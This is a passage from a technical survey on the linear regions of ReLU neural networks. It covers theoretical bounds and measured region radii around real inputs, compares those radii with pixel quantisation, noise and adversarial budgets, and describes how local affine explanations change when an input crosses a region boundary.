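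The heuristic also predicts that the radius follows an exponential distribution, so about one input in ten has a radius below a tenth of the average, and about one in a hundred has a radius below a hundredth of it. The average is therefore a poor guide to how far the explanation of a particular prediction holds, and finding that out requires computing the radius for that input. Hanin and Rolnick left the variance of the boundary volume to future work, and Özkan and Hirsch's results also cover only averages.

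### How well the assumptions fit trained networks and real inputs

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem allows random weights and biases to depend on one another, so in principle it covers networks trained from random starting points. But they note that the limits on gradients and bias density are not guaranteed to still hold after training. The biases of a single trained network are also fixed, so they have no density.

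Özkan and Hirsch tested how training changes the number of times neurons switch on or off along straight lines between data points. They used 569 records of breast tumours, with 30 features each, and networks with two layers of 64 neurons. Before training, their formula predicted 71.0 switches between a benign and a malignant record, and the measured average was 70.6. Training raised that count by 18.6%. It lowered the count by 24.1% between two malignant records, 22.5% between two benign ones and 4.3% between random points. Training therefore moved boundaries according to the classes, though the counts stayed within about a quarter of their initial values.

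**Uniformly distributed inputs.** A random point in a 784-dimensional box looks like static, and recognisable digits occupy a negligible share of the box. A trained network could therefore have boundaries very close to every real image without noticeably changing the average over the box.

This assumption is unnecessary in an untrained network. For any fixed input, a neuron's distance is at most ε only if its bias falls in an interval of length 2ε‖g‖₂, which happens with probability at most 2εB‖g‖₂. Summing over all neurons again gives 2GBNε, so the 1/N bound holds for a real photograph as well as for random noise. The argument fails after training because the biases then depend on the training data.

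The terms for edges and corners involve products of several neurons' gradients. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on these products grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers. This sum is about 0.003 for three layers of 1,024 neurons but 5 for fifty layers of 10, so the guarantee is much weaker for deep, narrow networks. Training can also increase the gradients, so that a smaller change in the input switches a neuron, unless the neurons' pre-activations grow too.

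### Inputs on a data manifold

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. Researchers often model them as points on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) extends the boundary-volume theorem to inputs on such a surface.

When an input moves along the surface, only the part of a neuron's gradient that lies along the surface matters. Tiwari and Konidaris therefore replace each gradient with its projection onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at the input. They prove that the average distance to a boundary, measured along the surface, is still at least a constant divided by N. The constant also depends on the surface's curvature and on how projection changes the gradients.

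If a gradient points in a random direction in 784 dimensions, its projection onto a 10-dimensional surface has about √(10/784), or a ninth, of its length. The pre-activation then changes about nine times more slowly along the surface than in its steepest direction. Tiwari and Konidaris's bound doesn't fully reflect this reduction because it uses the largest effect of projection anywhere on the surface.

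The distance to a boundary along the surface is never shorter than the straight-line distance to the same boundary. The surface distance measures how far an image can change while staying realistic before its explanation changes, whereas the region radius also allows changes that no photograph would show.

Tiwari and Konidaris trained a network on randomly labelled paintings of faces, then compared two paths between the same pair of images. One was a straight line, and the other ran through 100 intermediate faces from an image generator, which kept it close to the surface of face images. The density of linear regions was lower along the path through the generated faces. Tiwari and Konidaris have not proved a lower bound on boundary density for data manifolds, so the theory still allows regions to be much wider than 1/N along the manifold.

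### Local complexity around a trained network's data

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid the need for random weights and uniform inputs. They start from one network with fixed weights and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to its biases. At each input x, they define

f(x) = the limit, as a ball around x shrinks, of the average boundary volume in the ball divided by the ball's volume.

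The local complexity (LC) is the average of f over the data distribution. Its formula has the same three factors as Hanin and Rolnick's theorem, but each bias density is a Gaussian centred on the network's actual bias.

For small ε, the fraction of the data within ε of a boundary, averaged over the noise, is at most about 2ε · LC. If LC is 50, for example, at most about 10% of inputs lie within 0.001 of a boundary. LC depends on σ, which determines how close to zero a pre-activation must be to contribute much, so comparisons between networks require the same σ.

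Patel and Montúfar's main bounds connect local complexity to other properties of the network:

| Property | Relation to local complexity |
|---|---|
| Neuron gradients | LC is at most 1/(σ√(2π)) times the sum of the neurons' average gradient lengths. |
| Local rank: the number of independent directions in which a layer responds to small input changes | LC is at most a constant times the sum, over layers, of the square root of the average rank. |
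| Total variation: the average length of the output's gradient | LC is at least a multiple of the total variation, minus correction terms. |
| Size of the weights | An upper bound on LC grows with the overall size of the weights, raised to the power of the number of layers. |

The bound on weights suggests that penalising large weights during training could widen regions, because it lowers the upper limit on local complexity. The bound on total variation implies that a network whose output is steep around the data must also have many boundaries there, if the correction terms are small and later layers don't amplify changes much. But these bounds are inequalities with constants that can be large, and Patel and Montúfar found that local complexity does not always rise and fall with rank or total variation during training.

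### Counting regions around one input

Local complexity is still an average, whereas *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) bounds the number of regions a fixed network has inside a ball around one chosen input.

Their algorithm works layer by layer and calculates how much each pre-activation could change within a ball of radius r. If the largest possible change is smaller than the pre-activation's distance from zero, the neuron cannot switch. Otherwise, the algorithm counts it as one that might switch. If C neurons might switch, the ball contains at most 2ᶜ regions.

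The algorithm exactly combines the gradients of neurons that keep the same affine formula throughout the ball. For the other neurons, it adds up the largest possible changes, as if they could all occur together in the worst combination.

The three-neuron network from the previous section shows the effect at the input (1, 0.5), where the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2:

| Radius r | Largest change in z₁ and z₂ | Largest change in z₃ | Neurons that might switch | Bound on regions | Actual regions |
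|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.70 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

C is zero exactly when the algorithm finds that r‖g‖₂ is less than |z| for every neuron. This is the same condition as in the radius formula, so it means that r is smaller than the region radius. The algorithm therefore adds information only for larger balls, where it gives an upper bound on how many different explanations could apply near the input.

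That bound quickly becomes weak, because it doubles with each additional neuron that might switch. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on digit images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. They chose a small radius, 0.4, to keep the bound tight.

### The number of faces

Gaines and Bi prove a theorem about the shape of regions, which is that regions in d dimensions have at most 2d faces on average. They add the neurons one at a time, from the first layer to the last, and show that the number of faces never exceeds d times the number of regions.

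Suppose existing boundaries cut a new neuron's switching surface into p pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, which adds p regions. The pieces are p new faces, and the surface also splits q existing faces in two. These splits occur where the pieces meet, so if we treat the pieces as regions of the (d − 1)-dimensional surface, the splits are the faces between them. By the same theorem in d − 1 dimensions, q is at most (d − 1)p. The neuron therefore adds at most p + (d − 1)p = dp faces for the p regions it adds. Since each face belongs to two regions, the average number of faces per region is at most 2d.

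A d-dimensional cube has 2d faces, so an average region has no more faces than a cube. Gaines and Bi also prove that the average approaches 2d as a network with one hidden layer becomes wider.

This limit is compatible with a radius that shrinks like 1/N. Extra neurons can bring a region's faces closer to an input without giving the region more faces, just as a small cube has as many faces as a large one. The theorem also weights every region equally, but a randomly placed input is more likely to land in a large region.

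## Region sizes measured around real inputs

In the few trained networks that researchers have measured, a typical input is roughly 1/N away from the nearest edge of its region, where N is the number of neurons. With about a thousand neurons and pixel values between 0 and 1, that distance is around a thousandth of a unit. The same regions can extend more than ten units in other directions. Most of the measurements date from 2018 to 2020 and come from small image classifiers, though a few from 2026 cover other data.

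### Distance to the nearest edge

In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick studied networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels. For each network, they averaged the distance to the nearest region boundary over 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as MNIST images. The averages lay between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 192 neurons, that is 0.002 to 0.008. Repeating the measurement on training and test digits gave similar results. Individual distances varied by many orders of magnitude.

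In the same year, Lee and colleagues published the radii of the activation regions around 10,000 MNIST test digits. Their network had four layers of 300 neurons each and classified 98% of the digits correctly. The radii are measured with pixel values between 0 and 1, so turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.

The heuristic argument in the previous section predicts that these radii follow an exponential distribution. The median of an exponential distribution determines its other percentiles, so as a test, the table compares the measured radii with an exponential distribution that has the same median.

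| Test digits | ℓ₂ radius, measured | ℓ₂ radius, exponential | ℓ₁ radius, measured | ℓ₁ radius, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Median | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 75th percentile | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 |
| Largest of 10,000 | 0.0091 | about 0.0085 | 0.0866 | about 0.075 |

An exponential distribution fits closely in both norms, even though the network is trained and the inputs are real digits. It would also account for the wide variation that Hanin and Rolnick found. Among 10,000 points, the smallest distance should be around a ten-thousandth of the average and the largest about ten times the average. In Lee and colleagues' network, about one digit in ten should have an ℓ₂ radius below 0.0001.

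With N = 1,200 neurons, the median ℓ₂ radius of 0.0006 is about 0.7/N. The average of an exponential distribution is 1.44 times its median, so the average radius should be about 1.0/N, well inside Hanin and Rolnick's range. This agreement with the 1/N rule depends on the units, however, and Hanin and Rolnick do not state their pixel scale. Lee and colleagues rescaled the digits to a standard deviation of 1 before feeding them to the network, and in those units the average would be 3.4/N. Testing whether doubling N halves the radius would also require networks of different sizes.

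The formula for wide random networks with small biases, 1.25r/N, predicts an average radius of about 0.0003 for this network, a third of the average implied by the measurements. The difference could come from groups of neurons that switch in nearly the same place, or from larger biases. Measuring the same network before training would help separate the effect of training from that of the initial weights.

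The median ℓ₁ radius is about nine times the median ℓ₂ radius. For a single neuron, the ratio of the two radii would be 1 if the neuron responded to only one pixel and 28 if it responded equally to all 784. The neurons that determine the radius therefore seem to respond to many pixels, but unevenly. Ranking the digits by radius gives nearly the same order under either norm, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

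**Speech.** Lee and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time with the same neurons, to identify which of nine speakers had pronounced a Japanese vowel. The recordings had 7 to 29 time steps, with 12 values per step. The network's neurons use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so the network is still affine on each region. The median ℓ₂ radius was 0.00006, and the largest in the test set was 0.0004.

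The recurrent network has 512 neurons, but each can switch at every time step, so a recording can leave its region in 3,584 to 14,848 ways, depending on its length. If N is the number of ways, the median radius is between 0.2/N and 0.9/N. The comparison with digits is loose because Lee and colleagues did not normalise the recordings, so the distances are on a different scale.

For the 128-neuron network that Özkan and Hirsch trained on tumour records, the averages after training imply about 35 switches along the line between two malignant records and about 84 along the line between a malignant and a benign one. The average stretch within one region is therefore about 1/36 of the line in the first case and 1/85 in the second.

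Almost all of these switches change the explanation. In 159,094 of 159,100 measurements on networks before and after training, the number of switches equalled the number of changes in the output's slope. In the other six, one change was too small for the test to detect.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) followed lines through CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using two standard convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18. Their algorithm calculates where the line leaves the current region, steps just past that point and repeats. About 2% of the regions it found spanned at most a millionth of the line's length.

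### Distinct regions among test images

Lee and colleagues also found that their 10,000 MNIST test digits lay in 10,000 different complete linear regions. They could count these regions without tracing any region's full shape because the count is at most the number of different activation patterns among the digits and at least the number of different gradient tables. Both numbers were 10,000, so no two digits had the same coefficients in their exact explanations.

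This result depends on the size of the network. Chu and colleagues' ten-neuron networks have at most 1,024 activation patterns, so some of 10,000 images would have to share a pattern. With 1,200 neurons, there are enough possible patterns that each image could have its own.

For Lee and colleagues' network, a catalogue of regions like the one OpenBox builds would therefore need a separate entry for every test digit, and it would be unlikely to contain the region of a new digit. These conclusions do not follow from small radii alone, because a region with a nearby edge can still extend far enough to contain other images.

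### How a region can be both thin and long

Zhang and Wu measured how far regions extend in their 3,072-neuron digit network. For each test digit, they found the point in its region where the network was most confident in each class, then took the distance from the digit to the furthest of these points. Over 1,000 digits, this distance averaged 26.35 with the larger of their two learning rates and 23.81 with the smaller.

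Pixels in this experiment ranged from −1 to 1, so opposite corners of the input space were 56 units apart. The exact explanation of a digit therefore also holds for some inputs nearly half that distance away. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance was 27.08, in a space whose opposite corners were 111 units apart. The regions may extend further than these averages, because the most confident point for a class is not necessarily the furthest point in the region.

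The network often assigned the distant points to other classes. With the smaller learning rate, the region around a test digit contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes on average, compared with 1.1 for the larger learning rate. Zhang and Wu note that this contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that two points in the same region are unlikely to receive different classes.

If the 1/N rule from Lee and colleagues' network also holds for this one, the nearest edge would be about 0.0005 from the digit on Zhang and Wu's pixel scale, and the furthest point would be about 50,000 times as far away.

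A region can be wide even though a typical point inside it is very close to the boundary. For example, the space of all possible MNIST images, with pixels ranging from 0 to 1, is a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Its centre is 0.5 from every face, and its opposite corners are 28 apart. But the distance from a random point to the nearest face depends only on whichever of its 784 coordinates is closest to 0 or 1, and on average it is 0.5/785, or about 0.0006.

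A typical point in the cube of all possible images is only 0.0006 from the nearest face, which is the same as the median radius that Lee and colleagues measured. A region could therefore be as large as the whole space of images and still have a typical radius this small. Real regions are not cubes, but they also have many faces, and only one face needs to be close to make the radius small.

The region extends much farther in most directions than it does toward its nearest edge. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given neuron's gradient, so moving along it changes the pre-activation at only about 1/35 of the maximum rate on average. It also moves half of the pre-activations away from zero. If the neurons' distances are independent, the average distance to the region's edge in a random direction is therefore about 70 times the average radius, or 0.06 in Lee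 and colleagues' network.

Zhang and Wu's distances correspond to 12 or 13 units on the same 0-to-1 pixel scale. An input can move that far within a region only in a direction along which no pre-activation reaches zero, such as (3, −1) in the three-neuron network.

Regions can also be elongated when the input has only two dimensions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) approximates the regions of networks trained on Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescents of points, by recording activation patterns on a fine grid. An ordinary classifier had more regions than the three networks trained with other objectives, and its regions were the most elongated.

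### Whether regions are larger around data

Researchers disagree about whether real inputs lie in larger regions than other points. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) counted how many neurons switched between successive points along ellipses in the space of MNIST images. One ellipse passed through three training digits from different classes, another through three digits from the same class, and a third through random parts of the space. Fewer neurons switched near the training digits than elsewhere.

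Three later studies compared other points and used different measurements:

| Study | Inputs compared | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | Training digits and other points on ellipses | Neurons that switch between successive points | Fewer switches near digits |
| Hanin and Rolnick | Digits and random points with the same mean and variance | Average distance to the nearest boundary | Similar distances |
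| Zhang and Wu | Test digits and points on decision boundaries | Inradius | Usually larger at digits |
| Zhu and colleagues | Digits and random noise | Upper bound on the number of regions within a distance of 0.4 | More regions around training digits |

**Points between classes.** Zhang and Wu moved in a straight line from a test digit towards the average image of another class. At the last point that the network still assigned to the original class, the region was usually narrower than the one around the digit. They also followed the line from a digit to its adversarial example, a copy altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Where that line crossed the decision boundary, the inradii were more similar to those at the digits.

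Novak and colleagues' ellipse through different classes also passes between classes, so their result is consistent with Zhang and Wu's. Gamba and colleagues warn that sampling at equal steps can miss small regions. Novak and colleagues count every neuron whose state differs between successive points, so they miss a switch only when the neuron switches back before the next point. Such misses are most likely where boundaries are dense, so the true contrast between digits and other points may be larger than they measured.

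Zhu and colleagues found that balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. They compared 1,000 of their reduced training images of the digits 0 and 4 with test images and two kinds of random noise. One kind used the full range from black to white for every pixel, and the other used the range that each pixel had in the training images.

Brightness could explain at least part of this difference. In the formula 1.25r/N, the radius is proportional to r, the root-mean-square of the pixel values. With pixels between 0 and 1, r is about 0.33 for full-size MNIST digits and 0.58 for uniform noise. The formula therefore predicts a radius 1.7 times as large around the noise, even before training. Hanin and Rolnick used random points with the same mean and variance as the digits, which removes this effect, and found similar distances around both.

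Zhu and colleagues also averaged upper bounds that double with each neuron that might switch, so a few inputs can dominate the average. For example, the average bound is about 45 if 99 inputs have two such neurons each and one has twelve, but 32 if all 100 have five. A group of inputs can therefore have a higher average bound than another even when most of its members have fewer boundaries nearby.

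**Comparisons within and between classes.** Özkan and Hirsch's results on tumour records suggest how the other findings fit together. Training reduced the number of switches within each class and increased it between classes, but barely changed it between random points with the same scale as the data. Comparing data with points between classes would therefore show a clear difference, and a larger one than comparing data with random points of the same scale.

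The difference also depends on the layer. In a network with three hidden layers, training reduced the number of switches between malignant records by 7.7% in the first layer and 48.5% in the third. Novak and colleagues' plot of boundaries around training digits shows only the last hidden layer. If their network behaved the same way, the difference would look larger in the plot than it is across the whole network.

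The best-supported conclusion is that regions around data are larger than regions between classes. The evidence does not show that they are much larger than regions around random inputs of similar brightness. The size difference between regions around data and regions between classes is also modest compared with the variation among individual inputs. In Özkan and Hirsch's two-layer network, training increased the number of switches between classes by a factor of about 1.6 relative to the number within the malignant class. In Lee and colleagues' network, the 75th percentile of the ℓ₁ radius is nearly five times the 25th.

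In the three networks that Gaines and Bi examined, regions that contain training data also tend to have more than 2d faces, where d is the number of inputs. One network used 128 neurons to predict Californian house prices from eight features. They explored 8 million of its regions, sampled 10,000 training points, and added any of those points' regions that the search had missed. The other two networks classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

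Regions that contain data could have these higher face counts even if the data had no influence on where the boundaries lie. In random partitions of space, larger cells usually have more faces and are more likely to contain a randomly placed point. The counts therefore don't show that training enlarges regions around data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare regions that contain data with regions selected by random points of the same scale.

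## How region radius compares with noise, pixel steps and adversarial changes

In the MNIST network that Lee and colleagues measured, the median region radius is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary greyscale image can record. Such an image stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. The median ℓ₂ radius is 0.0006, about a sixth of that step. Noise and adversarial changes are usually much larger. Whether they switch a neuron depends on their direction as well as their size, and a switch usually leaves the predicted class unchanged.

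### Yardsticks on one scale

Distances from different studies are comparable only on the same pixel scale. Croce and colleagues use pixels between 0 and 1, and Lee and colleagues' published radii are on the same scale. Zhang and Wu use pixels between −1 and 1, so their distances have to be halved to match.

Researchers who study adversarial examples set a budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Croce and colleagues use budgets of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 0.3 in ℓ₂ for MNIST.

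| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ₂ length | Multiple of the median radius |
|---|---|---|
| One grey level in one pixel | 0.0039 | 7 |
| Rounding every pixel to the nearest grey level | 0.032 | 50 |
| One grey level in every pixel | 0.11 | 180 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel | 0.28 | 470 |
| The full ℓ₂ budget | 0.3 | 500 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1,700 |
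| The full ℓ∞ budget in every pixel | 2.8 | 4,700 |

The noise of a real sensor depends on the device and the light, so 0.01 is only an example. For any other level, the length is about 28 times the standard deviation per pixel. Training for longer or shorter would probably not bring the radius close to the size of these changes, since Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to a region boundary stayed roughly constant throughout training on MNIST.

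Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one grey level in one pixel, so the ℓ₂ distance between them is at least 0.0039. If the radii follow the exponential distribution that fits Lee and colleagues' measurements, only about 1% of digits have an ℓ₂ radius that large. For the rest, the ball in which the explanation is guaranteed to hold contains no other 8-bit image. The region may still contain others outside the ball, because it extends further in most directions.

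Real digits are much further apart than the minimum distance. Two scans that differ at 25 pixels, where one is black and the other white, are 5 units apart, more than 8,000 times the median radius.

The ℓ₁ radius is the length of the shortest single-pixel change that reaches the edge of the region. One grey level falls between its 25th percentile (0.0022) and its median (0.0053), so for at least a quarter of the digits, changing some pixel by one grey level changes the activation pattern. Under the exponential distribution, the share is about 40%. These figures assume the step is made in the most influential of the 784 pixels, and the same step in most other pixels would leave the pattern unchanged.

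The share of digits with a valid step of this kind may be smaller, because some pixels are already fully black or white. When Croce and colleagues excluded impossible changes from their ℓ₂ calculations, the guaranteed distances increased by 20% on average.

**Changes to every pixel.** Lee and colleagues do not report ℓ∞ radii, but an input's ℓ∞ radius never exceeds its ℓ₂ radius. The largest ℓ₂ radius among the 10,000 digits is 0.0091, so every digit's ℓ∞ radius is less than a tenth of the 0.1 budget. Budgets for colour images are usually smaller. Croce and colleagues allow two grey levels per value for CIFAR-10 and four for photographs of traffic signs.

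### Random changes and worst-case changes

The region radius is the distance from the input to the region's nearest edge, and random noise almost never points straight at that edge. If no earlier neuron switches, a change δ switches a neuron with pre-activation z and gradient g when g·δ has the opposite sign to z and |g·δ| > |z|. An attacker can align δ with g or −g, but in 784 dimensions the component of a random change along g is typically only 1/√784, or 1/28, of the change's length.

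If the noise has standard deviation s in each pixel, its total length is about 28s, but its component along any one gradient has a standard deviation of only s. A neuron at distance t from switching therefore switches with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t/s. This probability is 16% for a neuron at distance s, 2.3% at 2s and 0.1% at 3s.

Each neuron is unlikely to switch, but there are many neurons. In Lee and colleagues' network, the exponential fit implies about one neuron for every 0.0009 units of distance from a typical digit, or λ ≈ 1,155 per unit. Adding up the switching probabilities gives

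expected number of switches ≈ 0.4λs ≈ 460s.

If the neurons' distances are independent, the chance that none of them switches is e^(−460s).

| Noise | Standard deviation per pixel | Expected switches | Chance of no switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest grey level | 0.0011 | 0.5 | 59% |
| One grey level | 0.0039 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 1% of the range from black to white | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1% |
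| 10% of the range | 0.1 | 46 | Almost zero |

These numbers are estimates from the measured radii, not counts. They rely on neurons being as densely spaced at larger distances as they are near the digit, which is least certain for the last row. The first row also relies on rounding affecting every pixel, but rounding leaves a perfectly black background unchanged.

Noise of one grey level has a length of 0.11, or 180 times the median radius, yet it switches only about two of the 1,200 neurons. By the same estimate, about 130 neurons are within 0.11 of switching, and an attacker could switch any one of them with a change of that length. Comparing the noise's length with the radius therefore greatly overstates how many neurons the noise will switch. But a single switch ends the guarantee, and this noise causes at least one about five times out of six.

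Studies that count switches or regions have mostly changed inputs in other ways. Zhang and Wu started at each of 1,000 test digits and moved in 100 random directions, up to a distance of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. They drew these directions from those in which the local affine map keeps every class score constant. The paths crossed more regions in networks trained with batch normalisation or a smaller learning rate.

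*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) instead measures the percentage of ReLU neurons that switch during one step of an adversarial attack, with a step size of 0.01. With the paper's defence in place, most pre-activations were large compared with the change caused by the step, so neurons rarely switched. It also suggests that attackers could do better by starting from random points and switching many neurons, which exploits the network's nonlinearity.

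Sampling uniformly from a ball around the input tests almost no points near it, because in 784 dimensions 99% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.6% of its radius. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) avoids this by choosing a random direction first and then a distance drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum.

### The region edge and the decision boundary

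An input can leave its region without changing class, and it can change class without leaving its region. Croce and colleagues compare two distances to find out which comes first. The first, d_B, is the region radius. The second, d_D, is the distance at which the predicted class would change if the local affine map applied everywhere:

d_D = the minimum over other classes s of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖a_c − a_s‖*.

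Here c is the predicted class, f_c(x) is its score, and a_c is its row of coefficients in the local affine map. The calculation is the same as for a neuron's distance from switching, except that the difference between two scores replaces the pre-activation.

Let d_B be the distance from an input to the boundary of its activation region, and let d_D be the distance to the decision boundary of the network's local affine map. The lemma states that if d_D is no larger than d_B, then d_D is the exact distance to the network's decision boundary, because the network equals that map throughout the ball of radius d_B. If d_B is smaller, the class cannot change within d_B, but the true distance to the decision boundary may be much larger than d_B.

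The three-neuron network shows both cases. At the input (1, 0.5), the output is 0.2, its gradient is (1, 3) and the ℓ₂ region radius is 0.063. Suppose that outputs above 0.1 belong to one class and the rest to another. To change the class, the output must fall by 0.1, which takes a distance of 0.1/√10, or 0.032. This is less than the radius, so it is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

If the threshold is 1 instead, the output must rise by 0.8, which takes a distance of 0.253. The lemma guarantees only that the class stays the same within a distance of 0.063. In this case the true distance is still 0.253, because the region extends 0.79 along the gradient and no closer input reaches an output of 1.

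Croce and colleagues could rarely use the linear regions to determine the exact distance to the decision boundary for ordinarily trained networks. They also calculated lower and upper bounds on the average distance for 1,000 test images. The lower bounds come from a method that proves no shorter change can alter the class, and the upper bounds come from an attack that searches for a short change that alters it.

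| Images | Hidden layers | Share of images with a known exact distance | Bounds on the average ℓ₂ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1 | 0.02% | 0.34 to 0.98 |
| MNIST digits | 10 | 0.02% | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Clothing | 1 | 0.37% | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Clothing | 10 | 0.04% | 0.05 to 0.44 |

All of these networks have about 1,000 neurons, slightly fewer than Lee and colleagues' network. If their regions have a similar average radius, about 0.0009, the decision boundary of the one-layer digit network is roughly 400 to 1,100 times as far from a typical digit as the edge of the digit's region. The nearest real digit that the network assigns to another class lies beyond this boundary, so it is at least 0.34 away on average.

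The upper bounds can be loose for individual images. In a traffic-sign network that Croce and colleagues trained to have wider regions, they knew the exact distance for almost every test image. The attack's change was at least 10% longer than necessary for 18.5% of the images.

In a separate test of a one-layer digit network with 1,024 neurons, Croce and colleagues proved that about a third of the test digits stay correctly classified under any change within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.3. The network misclassified 9.7% of the digits under their attacks, compared with 1.7% without an attack. The rest were neither proven safe nor misclassified. For many digits, then, the predicted class is guaranteed over a distance hundreds of times the likely region radius.

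Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, tested convolutional networks with several attacks, including one that searches linear regions. This attack starts from the nearest correctly classified training image of another class and bisects the line between that image and the original to find a point near the decision boundary. It then finds the shortest move within that point's region that changes the class, and repeats the calculation in the regions of randomly sampled nearby points, checking up to 500 regions from each starting image.

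Under the strongest attack at each ℓ₂ budget, an ordinary MNIST network correctly classified 93% of the test digits at 0.5, 47% at 1.0 and 8% at 1.5. About half of the digits therefore have a class change within an ℓ₂ distance of 1.0, the same distance as changing every pixel by about nine grey levels.

The decision boundary is much closer for colour photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by one grey level gives a change of length 0.22. An ordinary convolutional network classified 89% of the original photographs correctly, but only 42% after adversarial changes of length up to 0.2. With the same limit, the accuracy of a residual network with 2.9 million neurons fell from 96% to 7%. For these networks, changes shorter than one grey level per value can alter most predictions as well as their explanations.

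### Different classes within one region

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that inputs in one region rarely receive different classes. How far Zhang and Wu's results contradict this depends on how the network was trained. For each class, Zhang and Wu find the point in a region where the network gives that class its highest probability, and they count the class as present if the network assigns that point to it. They can find the point reliably because the logarithm of a class's probability is concave within a region, so any local peak is also the highest value in the region.

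| Training method | Digits, larger learning rate | Digits, smaller learning rate | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.12 | 8.77 | 7.81 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.08 | 2.62 | 9.98 |
| Dropout, which turns off random neurons during training | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.90 |

The table gives the average number of classes per region, out of ten. Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion holds for most digits in some of these networks but fails badly in others, although all the digit networks classify between 97.5% and 98.3% of test images correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many classes a region contains. Zhang and Wu leave explaining these differences to future work.

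The search covers every combination of valid pixel values, most of which look nothing like a digit, so the suggestion could still hold for pairs of real images. Lee and colleagues' ordinary network provides no test of this, because no two test digits share a region. They also trained two networks to have wider regions. In the more accurate one, digits in the same region always had the same label, but the 10,000 test digits occupied 9,986 regions, so very few shared one. In the other, the test digits occupied 8,523 regions, and some regions contained different but similar-looking digits, such as a 1 and a 7.

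Other searches have also found decision boundaries inside regions. Croce and Hein report that an input's region sometimes contains the nearest class change. In traffic-sign networks, Croce, Rauber and Hein found pairs of images that looked very different and were far apart, yet lay in the same region and on the decision boundary. A single exact explanation applies on both sides of such a boundary, because the region's affine map gives the scores of all the classes.

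## How much the explanation changes when an input leaves its region

When an input leaves its region, the coefficients of its exact local explanation jump, while the network's output changes continuously. In a wide network, the jump from crossing a single face between regions is usually small relative to the coefficients. But noise can move a photograph across many faces, and the accumulated jumps can make the explanation very different even when the predicted class stays the same.

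### What one crossing does

Suppose an input crosses a face where exactly one neuron switches. Before the face, one output of the network, such as the score for one class, is f(x) = a·x + c. Beyond it, the same output is f′(x) = a′·x + c′. The neuron's pre-activation, z(x) = g·x + b, is zero on the face.

ReLU networks are continuous, so the two maps agree everywhere on the face. Their difference is an affine function that is zero wherever z is zero, so it must be a multiple of z. The change in the coefficients, a′ − a, is therefore a multiple of the neuron's gradient g.

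The size of that multiple depends on how strongly the neuron affects the output. Let v be the change in f per unit change in the neuron's output after ReLU. It equals the sum, over all active routes from the neuron to the output, of the products of the weights. The neuron adds v·z(x) to the output while it is on and nothing while it is off, so

a′ = a + vg if the neuron turns on

a′ = a − vg if the neuron turns off.

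The jump in the coefficients has length |v|·‖g‖₂, which is also the rate at which the old map's error grows with perpendicular distance beyond the face. At distance t, |z| is ‖g‖₂t, so the error is |v|·‖g‖₂·t until another neuron switches. If the jump has length 0.1, the old map is wrong by only 0.001 at a distance of 0.01, even though the coefficients changed by 0.1 at the face.

The explanation can change much more at one boundary of a region than at another. In the three-neuron network, turning off z₂ changes the coefficients from (1, 3) to (2, 2), whereas turning off z₃ changes them to (0, 0).

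The region radius depends on z and g but not on v, so it doesn't indicate how large the jump is. For example, dividing the outgoing weights of a neuron in the last hidden layer by 100 makes its jump 100 times smaller without moving any region boundary. Crossing the nearest face can therefore change the explanation by very different amounts for two inputs with the same radius.

Calculating the jump takes little extra work. Backpropagation from the output gives v for every neuron in one pass, and the radius calculation already provides the length of g. The experiments below measure changes in explanations differently.

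### How changes accumulate

After several crossings, the total change in the coefficients is the sum of the individual jumps. If the jumps all point the same way, the total grows in proportion to the number of crossings. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of that number. When unrelated jumps occur at regular intervals, doubling the distance multiplies the change in the coefficients by about 1.4 and the old map's error by about 2.8.

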